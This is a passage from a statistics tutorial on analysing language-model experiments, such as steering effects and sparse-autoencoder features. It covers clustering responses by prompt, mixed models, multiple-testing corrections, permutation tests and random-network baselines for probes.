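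The debate is mostly about yes-or-no scores, which are furthest from normal when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Averages of an activation over 50 responses are usually closer to normally distributed, so a paired t-test on ten prompt averages can work well. But averaging over responses doesn't remove skew in how the effect varies between prompts, and this skew is likely with sparse features.

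Suppose steering lowers a feature by about 0.1 in 90% of all possible openings and raises it by about 0.9 in the other 10%, so the true average effect is zero. A random set of ten openings has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of containing only openings where the feature falls. All ten differences are then close to −0.1, and the decrease is highly significant in a paired t-test. Switching to a non-parametric test doesn't help, since the signed-rank and sign-flip tests both give p = 0.002. Checking the differences for normality doesn't help either, because the sample contains none of the openings where the feature rises. With 40 openings, the t-test's false positive rate falls to about 9%.

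## How can every response be used without treating each as independent?

A researcher can average the responses to each prompt before testing, as in the steering example. Cluster-robust standard errors, the cluster bootstrap and mixed-effects models keep every response and account for the similarity between responses to the same prompt. When every prompt has the same number of responses, all four methods should give nearly the same standard error. They differ in how they handle unequal numbers of responses per prompt and small numbers of prompts.

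### Averaging within prompts

Averaging the responses to each prompt within each condition gives one difference per prompt for a paired t-test. With m prompts, the standard error is s_d/√m, where s_d is the standard deviation of the differences. The test assumes that prompts are independent, but responses to the same prompt can be related in any way. If the number of responses is the same for every prompt and condition, the p-value is the same as from a correct model of all the responses.

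When openings have unequal numbers of responses, a plain average wastes some information. Suppose a researcher has 20 openings, and the model often refuses to continue ten of them. Those ten have only five usable responses per condition, while the other ten have 50. With the steering example's variances, the differences have a variance of 0.448 for the openings with five responses and 0.160 for those with 50. A plain average of all 20 differences has a standard error of 0.123, and giving the more precise differences more weight would reduce it to 0.109. However, the weighted average mostly describes openings that the model rarely refuses, and steering may work differently on those.

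Averaging also handles only one kind of cluster at a time. If several models receive the same prompts, responses to the same prompt resemble each other, and so do responses from the same model. Lin recommends averaging when the conclusion is about the cluster averages, and one of the other three methods otherwise.

### Cluster-robust standard errors

A cluster-robust standard error leaves the estimate alone and changes only its uncertainty. For the mean ȳ of N responses, the variance is

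Var(ȳ) = (1/N²) × Σ_i [Σ_j (y_ij − ȳ)]²

The inner sum adds the deviations of all responses to prompt i, and the formula then squares the total. If the responses to a prompt are unrelated, their deviations mostly cancel. If they are all high or all low, the squared total is large and so is the variance. The researcher doesn't have to estimate the intraclass correlation or assume that it is the same for every prompt.

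When each prompt supplies equal numbers of responses in two conditions, the same approach gives the difference between the conditions a variance of

Var(d̄) = Σ_i (d_i − d̄)² / m²

where d_i is the difference for prompt i. Versions for regression can also include other predictors, such as the length of a response.

Many researchers who evaluate language models take this method from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Miller mainly deals with test questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one reading passage. Miller writes the formula as the usual variance plus a term for every pair of questions in the same group, which is the result of expanding the square in the first formula. *evalci* cites Miller for the finding that clustered standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones. An increase that large means the effective sample size is less than a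 ninth of the number of questions. Didenko and colleagues report that Miller recommends averaging repeated answers to each question before calculating the standard error across questions.

Later work has mostly accepted this but limited where it applies. Bowyer and colleagues found that correcting for clusters isn't enough when a benchmark is small. *evalci* argues that the statistics were already available but researchers lacked convenient software for them. Several studies from 2026 group questions more broadly than by passage, which can change their conclusions.

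### The cluster bootstrap

The cluster bootstrap works like the multi-bootstrap for training runs and test items, but it redraws only prompts. In each round, the researcher draws m prompts with replacement, keeps all the responses to each drawn prompt in every condition, and recalculates the result. The standard deviation of the results over thousands of rounds estimates the standard error, and the range of the middle 95% is a 95% confidence interval.

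Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, used this method to study whether misleading passages make six models abandon answers that they otherwise get right. Their 959 questions fall into 489 clusters that share a source, such as one US state's minimum-wage records. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew 489 clusters and gave every question a weight w_i, the number of times its cluster came up. A model's error rate in that round is then

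Σ_i w_i z_i / Σ_i w_i

where z_i is 1 if the model chose the misleading answer and 0 if it didn't. They used the same draws for all models and conditions, which kept the comparisons paired.

The bootstrap's main advantage is that it works for results with no simple formula for their standard error, such as a rank correlation. It assumes that the clusters are independent and that those in the data represent the population. Drawing single responses instead of whole prompts would break up the clusters and again treat the responses as independent. Redrawing the responses within each drawn prompt makes the interval somewhat too wide, because the differences between prompt averages already include random variation between responses.

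### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model describes where the variation comes from and estimates each part. Suppose several models receive the same prompts with and without steering. For a response to prompt i from model l, let x be 1 if the researcher steered the model and 0 otherwise:

y = β₀ + β₁x + a_i + b_i x + g_l + e

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β₀ | Average without steering |
| β₁ | Average effect of steering |
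| a_i | How far prompt i lies above or below the average |
| b_i | How much more or less steering affects prompt i than the average prompt |
| g_l | How far model l lies above or below the average |
| e | Variation between responses |

The a's, b's and g's are random effects. The software treats them as draws from normal distributions and estimates the variances of those distributions, rather than a separate free value for each prompt. Prompts and models are crossed, so each has its own term. The b_i are random slopes, which let the effect of x differ between prompts. If the conclusion covers models in general, the equation also needs a slope for each model. Six models are too few to estimate how much those slopes vary, so a researcher with six would normally treat the models as fixed effects and limit the conclusion to them.

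Leaving out the slopes b_i causes much the same error as treating responses as independent. In the steering example, with one model, 10 openings and 50 responses per opening in each condition, the slopes have a variance of 2 × 0.064 = 0.128. The full equation gives β₁ a standard error of √(0.128/10 + 2 × 0.8/500) = 0.126, as averaging did. Without b_i, the equation treats differences in the effect between openings as variation between responses. This raises the estimated response variance only from 0.80 to about 0.83, because the extra variation is spread over 1,000 responses, and the standard error falls to √(2 × 0.83/500) = 0.058.

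| Analysis of the steering example | Standard error | p |
|---|---|---|
| Responses as independent observations | 0.063 | 0.002 |
| Mixed model without slopes | 0.058 | 0.0005 |
| Cluster-robust, uncorrected | 0.120 | about 0.1 |
| Cluster bootstrap | 0.120 | about 0.1 |
| Averaging within openings | 0.126 | 0.15 |
| Mixed model with slopes | 0.126 | 0.15 |

The mixed model without random slopes gives an even smaller p-value than the test that ignores openings. It accounts for differences in the average level of each opening, which lowers the standard error, but not for differences in the effect of steering between openings. If steering had no average effect, this model would still give a significant result about 37% of the time at a 5% threshold. An analysis described as "a mixed model with a random effect for prompt" may therefore still contain pseudoreplication.

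Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) showed this problem in simulations of psychology experiments and advised researchers to "keep it maximal" by including every random slope the design allows. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2017) replied that maximal models lose power when the slopes hardly vary, and recommended keeping only the random effects the data support.

In the steering example, including an unnecessary slope reduces power only modestly. If steering affected every opening equally and the true effect were 0.20, the model with slopes would detect it about 88% of the time, compared with 94% for the model without them. A test of whether the slopes vary is reliable with 50 responses per opening and condition. With only five, it would usually miss the variation in this example, and dropping the slopes would raise the false positive rate to about 10%. For an experiment with one condition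 and one kind of cluster, including the slope without testing for it is safer. Matuschek and colleagues' advice is more useful for designs with many conditions, where the maximal model can have dozens of variances to estimate.

Mixed models also depend more on their assumptions than the other methods do. With few prompts, the software may fail to find a solution, or it may estimate the slope variance as zero, which is equivalent to leaving the slopes out. Yes-or-no outcomes need a logistic mixed model. But mixed models weight unequal clusters sensibly, can handle crossed prompts and language models, and estimate how much variation comes from each.

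### Few clusters

The uncorrected robust standard error in the table is 0.120 rather than 0.126 because its formula divides by m² instead of the usual m(m − 1). The bootstrap has the same bias, since a sample of ten prompts varies less around its own mean than around the population's. Using the normal multiplier of 1.96 further understates the uncertainty. Together, the two errors affect a test of normally distributed differences as follows.

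| Prompts | False positive rate at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|
| 5 | 15% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 7% |
| 50 | 6% |

These rates apply when every prompt has the same number of responses. A few very large clusters can make the true rates much higher. Didenko and colleagues cite Cameron and Miller (a different Miller) for a standard minimum of about 50 clusters. They add that studies comparing 11 to 20 language models, where each model is a cluster, would have false positive rates of 8% to 12%.

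Several corrections are available:

- **A t distribution.** Multiplying the variance by m/(m − 1) and using m − 1 degrees of freedom is exact in the balanced example. With unequal clusters, the suitable number of degrees of freedom is lower, and software can estimate it with Satterthwaite's method. Mixed models need a similar adjustment.
- **The jackknife.** The researcher leaves out each prompt in turn and calculates how much the result changes. In the steering example, this gives a standard error of 0.126. It also reveals whether one prompt is responsible for the result.
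- **The wild cluster bootstrap.** Instead of drawing prompts, the researcher fits the model with the effect set to zero, then randomly flips the signs of all the residuals belonging to a prompt at once. In the steering example, this is the same as the sign-flip test, and p is 0.18.

When there are few clusters, Lin advises using such corrections instead of conventional robust standard errors, or at least checking how much the result depends on the method. None of these methods helps if the ten prompts miss a rare kind of opening on which steering has a strong effect.

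### When a higher level changes the result

All four methods require the researcher to decide what a cluster is. Didenko and colleagues cite Abadie and colleagues' argument that the choice depends on how the researcher sampled the units and assigned the treatment, not just on whether the observations are correlated. If a researcher picks ten topics and writes several questions about each, topics are the clusters for a claim about other topics, even if every question is worded differently.

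*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested whether politically loaded wording or assumptions in a question shift a model's stance. It compared opposite versions of the questions in 23 combinations of topic and country, for ten models, two answer formats and two kinds of framing. All 40 of the resulting comparisons were significant in paired tests across the 23 combinations. But those combinations may not be independent, because six of the ten topics appeared in all three countries. A model that reacts strongly to loaded questions about climate policy in Britain may well do so for Australia too.

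Clustering by topic left 38 of the 40 results significant. The exceptions were the effects of loaded assumptions in multiple-choice questions on Command A (0.37 points on a five-point scale), where the p-value rose from 0.017 to 0.102, and on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.34 points), where it rose from 0.022 to 0.164. A smaller effect of loaded terms on Gemini (0.16 points) remained significant, presumably because it was more consistent across topics. Effect size alone therefore doesn't show which results will remain significant after clustering. With only ten topics, the clustered p-values also depend on the small-sample correction.

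In another part of the study, 2,700 invented user profiles preceded 116 survey questions. Here the clusters are crossed, because responses can be similar if they share either a question or a profile. Two-way clustering allows for both:

V = V_question + V_profile − V_both

The first two terms are cluster-robust variances, one clustered by question and the other by profile. The last term clusters only responses that share both, and the formula subtracts it because the first two terms both include it. With this correction, several effects of the user's race and age were no longer significant. In the original analysis, even a tiny difference could be significant because there were around 300,000 responses per model. The effect of the user's stated ideology was much larger.

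Wang and colleagues also grouped the data more coarsely by linking questions that shared documents or sources for their wrong answers. This reduced the 489 clusters to 132 groups.

| Difference in the rate of misleading answers | Points | Interval with 489 clusters | Interval with 132 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| False passage compared with a true one about the wrong time, place or entity | 46.12 | 41.86 to 49.95 | 30.03 to 57.11 |
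| False passage before the correct one, compared with after it | 34.19 | 30.20 to 38.02 | 14.93 to 47.04 |
| True but irrelevant passage before the correct one, compared with after it | 0.89 | 0.33 to 1.55 | −0.04 to 3.03 |

(The first row has 97.5% intervals and the others have 95% intervals.)

The two large effects survived, but the small one did not. The intervals became 2.5 to 4 times as wide, which is more than 132 groups of equal size could explain, so some groups must be very large. The 400 minimum-wage questions may be one such group, since they may be linked through wrong answers taken from other states' records. If they formed a single group, the effective number of groups would be below six, and the bootstrap would leave that group out of about 37% of its rounds. The wider intervals are a useful warning, but their exact limits may be unreliable.

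Higher-level clustering doesn't always make much difference. In *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 pairs of scenarios in which one fact determines whether an AI agent's planned action is safe. Because they built the pairs from templates, they repeated their analysis with 43 template families as clusters, and again with 51 groups defined by family and setting. The main conclusions held. For instance, when they tested whether the way of presenting the choice affected the six models differently, the p-value was 2 × 10⁻²¹ in the original analysis and 4 × 10⁻²¹ with the 43 families as clusters.

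That p-value is still calculated as if the variances were known. A test that accounts for estimating them from 43 families would give roughly 10⁻⁹, which leads to the same conclusion, but 43 clusters can't support a p-value of 10⁻²¹. Chen and colleagues also repeated the analysis leaving out each family in turn. Only one effect ever changed sign, and it was already close to zero.

Responses can also be clustered because they share a treatment. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, asked three models to check correct solutions to maths problems. In some conditions, the prompt first showed an episode in which the model had checked and repaired a different solution. These episodes reduced false alarms. The study used 465 solutions but only 50 episodes, so a peculiarity in one episode could affect the responses to about nine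 solutions.

Resampling episodes instead of solutions widened the intervals for the main comparison by a median of 14%. Across all comparisons, about a quarter of the intervals became narrower. An estimated clustered standard error can be smaller than the usual one by chance, or because observations in the same cluster tend to differ from each other. A researcher should therefore choose the clusters before seeing which choice gives the smaller p-value.

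### More prompts or more responses

With m prompts and k responses to each in both conditions, the variance of the estimated steering effect is

(2σ_PC² + 2σ_R²/k) / m

where σ_PC² is the prompt-by-condition variance, 0.064 in the steering example, and σ_R² is the response variance, 0.8. If the total number of responses is fixed at 1,000, mk is 500, so the second part always contributes 1.6/500 = 0.0032. Only the first part changes, and it shrinks with every added prompt.

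| Openings | Responses per opening and condition | Standard error | p for a difference of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 0.126 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 25 | 0.098 | 0.055 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.076 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.067 | 0.004 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.059 | 0.0007 |

Adding openings always reduces the standard error here, but the first few additions reduce it most. Going from 10 to 20 openings lowers it by 0.028, while going from 100 to 500 lowers it by only 0.008. It is usually still worth collecting at least two responses per opening in each condition, to separate differences between openings from random variation.

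Writing good prompts takes work, however. If one prompt costs as much as c responses, the best number of responses per prompt and condition is

k = √(c/2 × σ_R²/σ_PC²)

With the example's variances, k is 5 if a prompt costs as much as 4 responses, and 25 if it costs as much as 100. The exact number isn't critical. In the second case, using 50 responses per prompt instead of 25 on the same budget raises the standard error from 0.120 to 0.126.

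Didenko and colleagues report similar results from model evaluations. In one analysis, increasing the number of repeats from 1 to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. In another, GPT-4 judged pairs of answers. It agreed with people 60.9% of the time when the budget was used to repeat judgments, and 62.5% when part of it was used to vary the order of the answers.

Miller warns against setting the temperature to zero as a way to remove the variation between responses. Suppose a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At a temperature of 1, the average of many answers to a question approaches that probability, which has a variance of 1/12 across questions. At zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every question scores 0 or 1 and the variance is 1/4. A single answer per question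 at a temperature of 1 gives the same variance, but at zero, repeating the question cannot reduce it.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri sampled eight responses per solution at a temperature of 0.7 for a related reason. If an episode lowers a model's probability of raising a false alarm from 40% to 35%, its more likely answer stays the same, so an experiment at temperature zero would show no change.

New prompts also have to differ enough from the existing ones to count as independent. If a language model expanded 10 openings to 100 and each variation reacted to steering exactly as its original does, the standard error would stay at 0.126.

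## How should p-values be corrected when many features are tested?

Most of the tests so far examined one feature. A researcher who tests a whole dictionary needs a stricter threshold than p < 0.05, because about 5% of the features that don't respond to the condition will pass that threshold by chance. If none of the 16,384 features in a small *Gemma Scope* dictionary respond to the narrator's mood, about 819 will still pass. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), which looks for patterns in the edits that automatic prompt-writing tools make, uses the same calculation to estimate three false positives in 60 tests.

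A correction can limit one of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the whole set of tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. Limiting the family-wise error rate suits a claim about a particular feature, such as that it marks fear. In a list of candidates for further study, a few wrong entries do little harm, so limiting the false discovery rate is more suitable.

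### Four procedures on ten p-values

Suppose a researcher tests ten features and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. Seven are below 0.05. The other columns give the threshold for each rank under four procedures.

| Rank | p | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 | 0.0034 |
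| 3 | 0.0060 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.0210 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.0230 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.0280 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.0300 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.0410 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | 0.0350 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | 0.2000 | 0.0050 | 0.0167 | 0.0400 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.4600 | 0.0050 | 0.0250 | 0.0450 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.8100 | 0.0050 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0171 |
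| **Significant** | 7 uncorrected | 1 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

Bonferroni's method divides 0.05 by the number of tests, m, and compares every p-value with the result. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive, at or below 5% however the features are correlated. Each feature without an effect has at most a 0.05/m probability of passing, and the family-wise error rate can't exceed the sum of those probabilities.

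Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Here it stops at the fourth. It has the same guarantee as Bonferroni's method, again under any dependence between the tests. Suppose m₀ of the features have no effect. When the procedure reaches the first of these, at least m₀ features remain, so the threshold is at most 0.05/m₀. A false positive therefore requires one of the m₀ features to have a p-value below 0.05/m₀, which happens at most 5% of the time. Holm's thresholds are never lower than Bonferroni's, so there is no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni. With 16,384 features, though, Holm's threshold rises by only 0.6% after 100 significant results.

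Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a different procedure, which compares the i-th smallest p-value with a threshold of i × 0.05/m. It finds the largest i whose p-value is at or below its threshold, then declares that feature and every feature with a smaller p-value significant. Here the largest i is six, so the fourth feature is significant even though its p-value is above its own threshold, because the fifth and sixth p-values are below theirs.

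The formula estimates the share of false positives among the features that pass. If none of the ten features had an effect, an average of 0.28 of them would pass a cutoff of 0.028. Six features pass, so the estimated share is 0.28/6, or 4.7%. The procedure picks the longest list for which this estimate is at or below 5%.

The original proof of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure covers independent tests. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) extends it to positive regression dependency, which roughly means that a higher test statistic for a feature without an effect never makes high statistics for the others less likely. Features may violate this condition, for example in a TopK dictionary, where only a fixed number can be active at each token and one feature's activation can therefore displace another's. The paper also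 gives a procedure that allows any dependence by dividing every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests.

That sum is 2.93 for ten tests. In the table, the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure finds fewer features than Holm's, even though it controls a more lenient error rate. For 16,384 tests the sum is 10.3, so the procedure is equivalent to running Benjamini-Hochberg at about 0.5% instead of 5%. It can then find more features than Bonferroni only if it finds at least 11.

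| Procedure | What it limits | Dependence it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Family-wise error rate | Any |
| Holm | Family-wise error rate | Any |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | False discovery rate | Independence or positive regression dependency |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | False discovery rate | Any |

A false discovery rate of 5% is an average over repeated experiments, so more than 5% of the features in a given list may be false discoveries. If 16,384 features were exact copies of each other and had no effect, their p-values would all be equal. Benjamini-Hochberg would then select none of them in 95% of experiments and all of them in the other 5%. The false discovery rate would be exactly 5%, but every non-empty list would be entirely false. Real features are far less correlated, but an unusual set of openings can still produce a long list of mostly false discoveries.

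### Flipping whole prompts

Bonferroni and Holm ignore correlations, which makes them too strict when many features rise and fall together. The maximum-statistic permutation method takes the correlations from the data. In the story experiment, every feature has 40 differences between "afraid" and "calm", so the data form a table with 40 rows and 16,384 columns. The researcher proceeds as follows:

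1. Calculate t for every feature.
2. Toss a coin for each opening. If it lands tails, reverse the signs of all 16,384 differences in that row.
3. Recalculate t for every feature and record only the largest, ignoring its sign.
4. Repeat the second and third steps several thousand times.

A feature's corrected p-value is the share of recorded maxima that are at least as large as its own t, counting the real data as one of the arrangements. If no feature responds to the narrator's mood, the largest real t comes from the same distribution as the recorded maxima, so it falls in their top 5% no more than 5% of the time. Features that do respond can only raise the maxima, which makes the threshold stricter than necessary for the rest. The method therefore controls the family-wise error rate, provided the openings are independent and the sign flips are valid for each one.

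Flipping the signs of whole rows preserves the correlations between features. If an opening about a funeral raises the features for death, ceremonies and sadness together, all three change sign together. The threshold would be t = 2.02 if the 16,384 features were copies of one another, the same as for a single test with 40 openings, and about 5.4, close to Bonferroni's, if they were independent and normally distributed. For real features it lies between these values, and the researcher can find it without estimating any correlations.

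Researchers should usually compare t-values rather than raw differences. With raw differences, nearly every maximum could come from a feature with activations in the hundreds, which could hide a consistent change in a feature with smaller activations.

### Ten prompts and 16,384 tests

If the researcher runs a separate sign-flip test for each feature and applies Bonferroni's correction, the threshold is 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003. With B random flips, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so the researcher needs at least 327,679 flips before any feature can pass. The maximum-statistic method needs far fewer flips, because its p-values are already corrected and can be compared directly with 0.05.

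More computation solves that problem, but it can't make up for too few prompts. With ten prompts, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/1,024, which is 640 times Bonferroni's threshold, so no feature can pass, however large its effect.

Benjamini-Hochberg is less strict, but only if many features reach the minimum possible p-value. With ten prompts, it requires at least 640 features that each have differences of the same sign on every prompt. Chance alone would produce about 32.

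| Prompts | Smallest sign-flip p | Can a feature pass Bonferroni? | Features needed at that p for Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0078 | No | 2,560 |
| 10 | 0.0020 | No | 640 |
| 12 | 0.0005 | No | 160 |
| 15 | 0.00006 | No | 20 |
| 20 | 0.000002 | Yes | 1 |

Brain studies have the same limit. With eight participants and 400 parcels, no parcel can pass Bonferroni correction in a sign-flip test, and Benjamini-Hochberg requires at least 63 parcels in which all eight participants' effects have the same sign.

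The maximum-statistic method can still work with ten prompts, because it compares the sizes of the t-values across features. But if the features are independent and normal, t has to exceed about 10, so the mean difference must be more than three times the standard deviation of the differences. With 40 prompts, 0.9 standard deviations would be enough. The method also needs a statistic that depends on the size of the differences. If the researcher used signed ranks, almost every arrangement would contain features whose ten differences all have the same sign. Those features would tie with the best real feature, so nothing could be significant.

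A t-test can produce a p-value of 0.000003 from ten prompts, but that value is accurate only if the differences are normally distributed far into the tails, which is unlikely for sparse features.

### No correction repairs a wrong unit

All these procedures assume that a feature without an effect has a p-value below 0.01 only 1% of the time, below 0.001 only 0.1% of the time, and so on. Pseudoreplication breaks that assumption most severely for the smallest p-values, which the corrections rely on.

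In the steering example, a test that treated responses as independent had a standard error half as large as it should have been. Suppose the researcher measures 16,384 features with the same variances, and steering affects none of them on average. The mistaken test would make every feature's t-value about twice as large as it should be. On average, more than 300 features would then survive Bonferroni's correction, instead of the intended 0.05. If the features were independent, Benjamini-Hochberg would let through about 3,200 false positives.

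Generating more responses would only increase these numbers. The maximum-statistic method fails in the same way if the researcher shuffles individual responses instead of whole openings.

### Which tests belong together

The set of tests that a correction covers is called a family, and its size can determine whether a result is significant. Under Bonferroni, a p-value of 0.001 is significant in a family of 20 tests but not in a family of 100. A useful rule is to include every test that the researcher could have picked out to report. If the researcher would have reported whichever feature responded most strongly to the "afraid" line, the family includes all 16,384 tests. If an earlier study had already identified feature 7,012 as a marker of fear, and the researcher planned to test only that feature, the family has one member, even if the software also calculated the other 16,383.

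Nadaf applies Holm's method within families of tests. The permutation tests use 10,000 rearrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001. This is low enough for families of up to 500 tests. In a larger family, even the strongest possible result would fail at the first step of Holm's method.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) looks for features associated with a model's answers in eleven tasks, and applies Benjamini-Hochberg separately within each task. This is reasonable if each task is a separate question and the researchers report all of them. It would be a problem if they reported only the tasks with significant features. If nine tasks had no real associations and were independent, there would still be a 37% chance that at least one of them yielded a "significant" feature, and every feature found in those tasks would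 be a false positive.

Pooling all tests into one family also causes a problem under Benjamini-Hochberg, because strong results loosen the threshold for weak ones. If 500 features in a dictionary obviously respond to a condition, the next feature needs a p-value of only about 0.0015, compared with about 0.000003 without them. Researchers could therefore get a doubtful feature onto the list of significant features by adding tests they already know will be positive. Bonferroni's method avoids this problem because adding tests can only make it stricter.

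Researchers disagree about whether planned tests need correction. Suppose a researcher commits in advance to running and reporting three tests, one each for fear, anger and sadness. One argument against correcting is that the tests answer separate questions, each with its own 5% risk of a false positive. If three researchers had each run one test, nobody would ask them to correct for one another's work. Correction would also make each real effect harder to detect because the researcher had tested two other emotions.

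The argument for correcting planned tests is that three independent tests at the 0.05 level have a 14% chance of at least one false positive when there are no real effects, whether or not anyone planned them, and readers tend to remember the significant result. A plan can also list every feature in a dictionary, so planning doesn't necessarily keep the number of tests small.

Much of this disagreement goes away once the researcher states the conclusion. If the researcher claims that the model represents at least one of the three emotions, any of the tests could have supplied the evidence, so they form a family and their p-values need to be corrected together. If the researcher draws a separate and equally prominent conclusion about each emotion, there is a good case for leaving the p-values uncorrected. If the claim requires all three tests to be significant at the 5% level, no correction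 is needed, because the chance of a false claim is already at most 5%. In every case, readers need to know how many tests the researcher ran.

### Layers, token positions and steering strengths

Papers often report fewer tests than the researcher ran. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers. With a dictionary of 16,384 features at each layer, a search through the whole model covers 425,984 features, and the Bonferroni threshold falls to about 0.0000001. If the researcher tests each feature's value at the last token, its average over tokens and its highest value over tokens, the number of tests rises to nearly 1.3 million.

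Even a study of one direction can involve many unreported tests. A researcher might test a fear direction at 26 layers, with three ways of combining tokens and five steering strengths, and report only the best of the 390 combinations, as "steering at layer 14 with strength 8". If the researcher varied only the layer and the results at each layer were independent, the best layer would have p < 0.05 in 74% of experiments where no layer has a real effect. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the true rate is lower, but it can't be calculated from the number of layers alone.

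The maximum-statistic method can correct for a search over layers, positions and strengths if the researcher repeats the entire search after each round of random sign flips. In each round, the researcher records the highest t-value among the 390 combinations. Comparing the reported combination's t-value with these maximums accounts for both the size of the search and the similarity between layers. The researcher must keep the results for all 390 combinations, including the unpromising ones. Alternatively, the researcher can fix the layer, position and strength before collecting the data, or choose them on separate prompts.

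### Choosing features and testing them on the same prompts

A single test can also involve thousands of comparisons if the researcher used the same data to choose what to test. Suppose none of the 16,384 features respond to the narrator's mood. The researcher picks the 100 with the largest increases across the 40 openings, averages their differences within each opening, and runs a paired test on the 40 averages. That test doesn't account for the 16,384 comparisons used to pick the features.

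If the features are independent and equally variable, the chosen 100 average 2.8 standard errors above zero from selection alone. Averaging 100 features divides the standard error by 10, so the test gives t ≈ 28. This result is worthless because the same openings were used to choose the features and to test their average, even though the unit of analysis is right, the test suits the design, and there is only one p-value to correct. On 40 new openings, the expected average of these features would be zero.

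Guo, Li and Chen avoid this by using 7,063 prompts to test and choose features, and another 1,755 to measure the effects of intervening on them. Such a split has to keep each unit of analysis on one side. If responses to the same opening, or paraphrases of the same prompt, end up on both sides, a feature that reacts to a peculiarity of that text will appear to replicate.

Splitting the data leaves fewer prompts for the final test, but it can still make smaller effects detectable. With all 40 openings and 16,384 tests, Bonferroni requires an effect of about 0.86 standard deviations. If the researcher instead uses 20 openings to choose five features and the other 20 to test them, each feature needs a p-value below 0.01, which corresponds to an effect of about 0.64 standard deviations. A feature with a real effect can only be detected this way if it is among the five chosen.

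Researchers can also use the same data to reduce the number of tests, as long as they choose which features to test without looking at the conditions. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) ranks features by their average absolute activation over all texts and keeps the top k. It then uses knockoffs, synthetic copies of the features that keep their correlations but have no connection of their own to the label being predicted. A feature counts as a discovery if it predicts the label better than its copy does by a margin set to control the false discovery rate.

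The same first step works in the story experiment. Swapping "calm" and "afraid" within an opening doesn't change a feature's average over both conditions, so the filter would keep the same features in every rearrangement, and the permutation test remains valid. Keeping the features with the largest difference between conditions would make the test invalid, because the test measures that difference. The filter also narrows the conclusion, because a rare feature that only responds to terrified narrators may never be tested.

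### Dead salmon

The best-known warning about uncorrected tests comes from brain imaging. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, 2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis without correction found voxels that seemed to respond. A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so even a threshold of p < 0.001 would produce about 130 false positives.

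Some neuroscientists thought that corrections were too conservative and would hide real activity. In *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis*, Murphy reports Bennett's suggestion that researchers publish both corrected and uncorrected results. Murphy also objects that the salmon study had only one fish. One fish is enough to show that an analysis can find emotion where there is none, but not to show how often this happens.

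*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats this demonstration with a language model. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with completely random weights and averages the activations over each sentence. At every layer, it then tests whether the main directions of variation in these averages correlate with the sentiment of the reviews. Several correlations have p < 0.05, although the network is untrained. The paper deliberately omits the correction, and according to the paper, these correlations would probably not remain significant with one.

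The paper's other experiments are more worrying, because correcting the p-values wouldn't help. They use probes, which are simple models trained to predict a property of the text from a network's activations. Researchers usually compare a probe's accuracy with the accuracy of guessing. The paper also compares it with the accuracy of probes on randomised networks.

| What the probe predicts | Trained model | Randomised networks | Result |
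|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | All weights random | Every layer beats guessing by a wide margin, but none differs significantly from the random networks |
| Parts of speech | BERT | All weights random | Only the middle layers do significantly better than the random networks |
| Location of places | Pythia 160M | Word embeddings kept, later layers random | The final layers do significantly better than the random networks |

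A random network can support accurate probes because it still gives every word its own vector. Given enough reviews, a probe can learn that the vector for "awful" goes with bad ones. The null hypothesis that the probe is guessing is therefore false, and a test should reject it even after correction. But rejecting it doesn't show that BERT learned to represent sentiment, so that claim needs a different null hypothesis. In the test of locations, the embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance, before any layer had processed them. Keeping those embeddings in the randomised networks isolates what the later layers add.

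The p-value for a randomised-network test uses the same formula as the one for random sign flips, with random networks in place of flips. The sentiment test used 20 random networks, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If even one of them scores at least as well as the trained network, the p-value rises to 0.095. The lack of significant layers is therefore weak evidence that BERT's layers add nothing, and the paper notes that the later layers increasingly outperformed the random ones.

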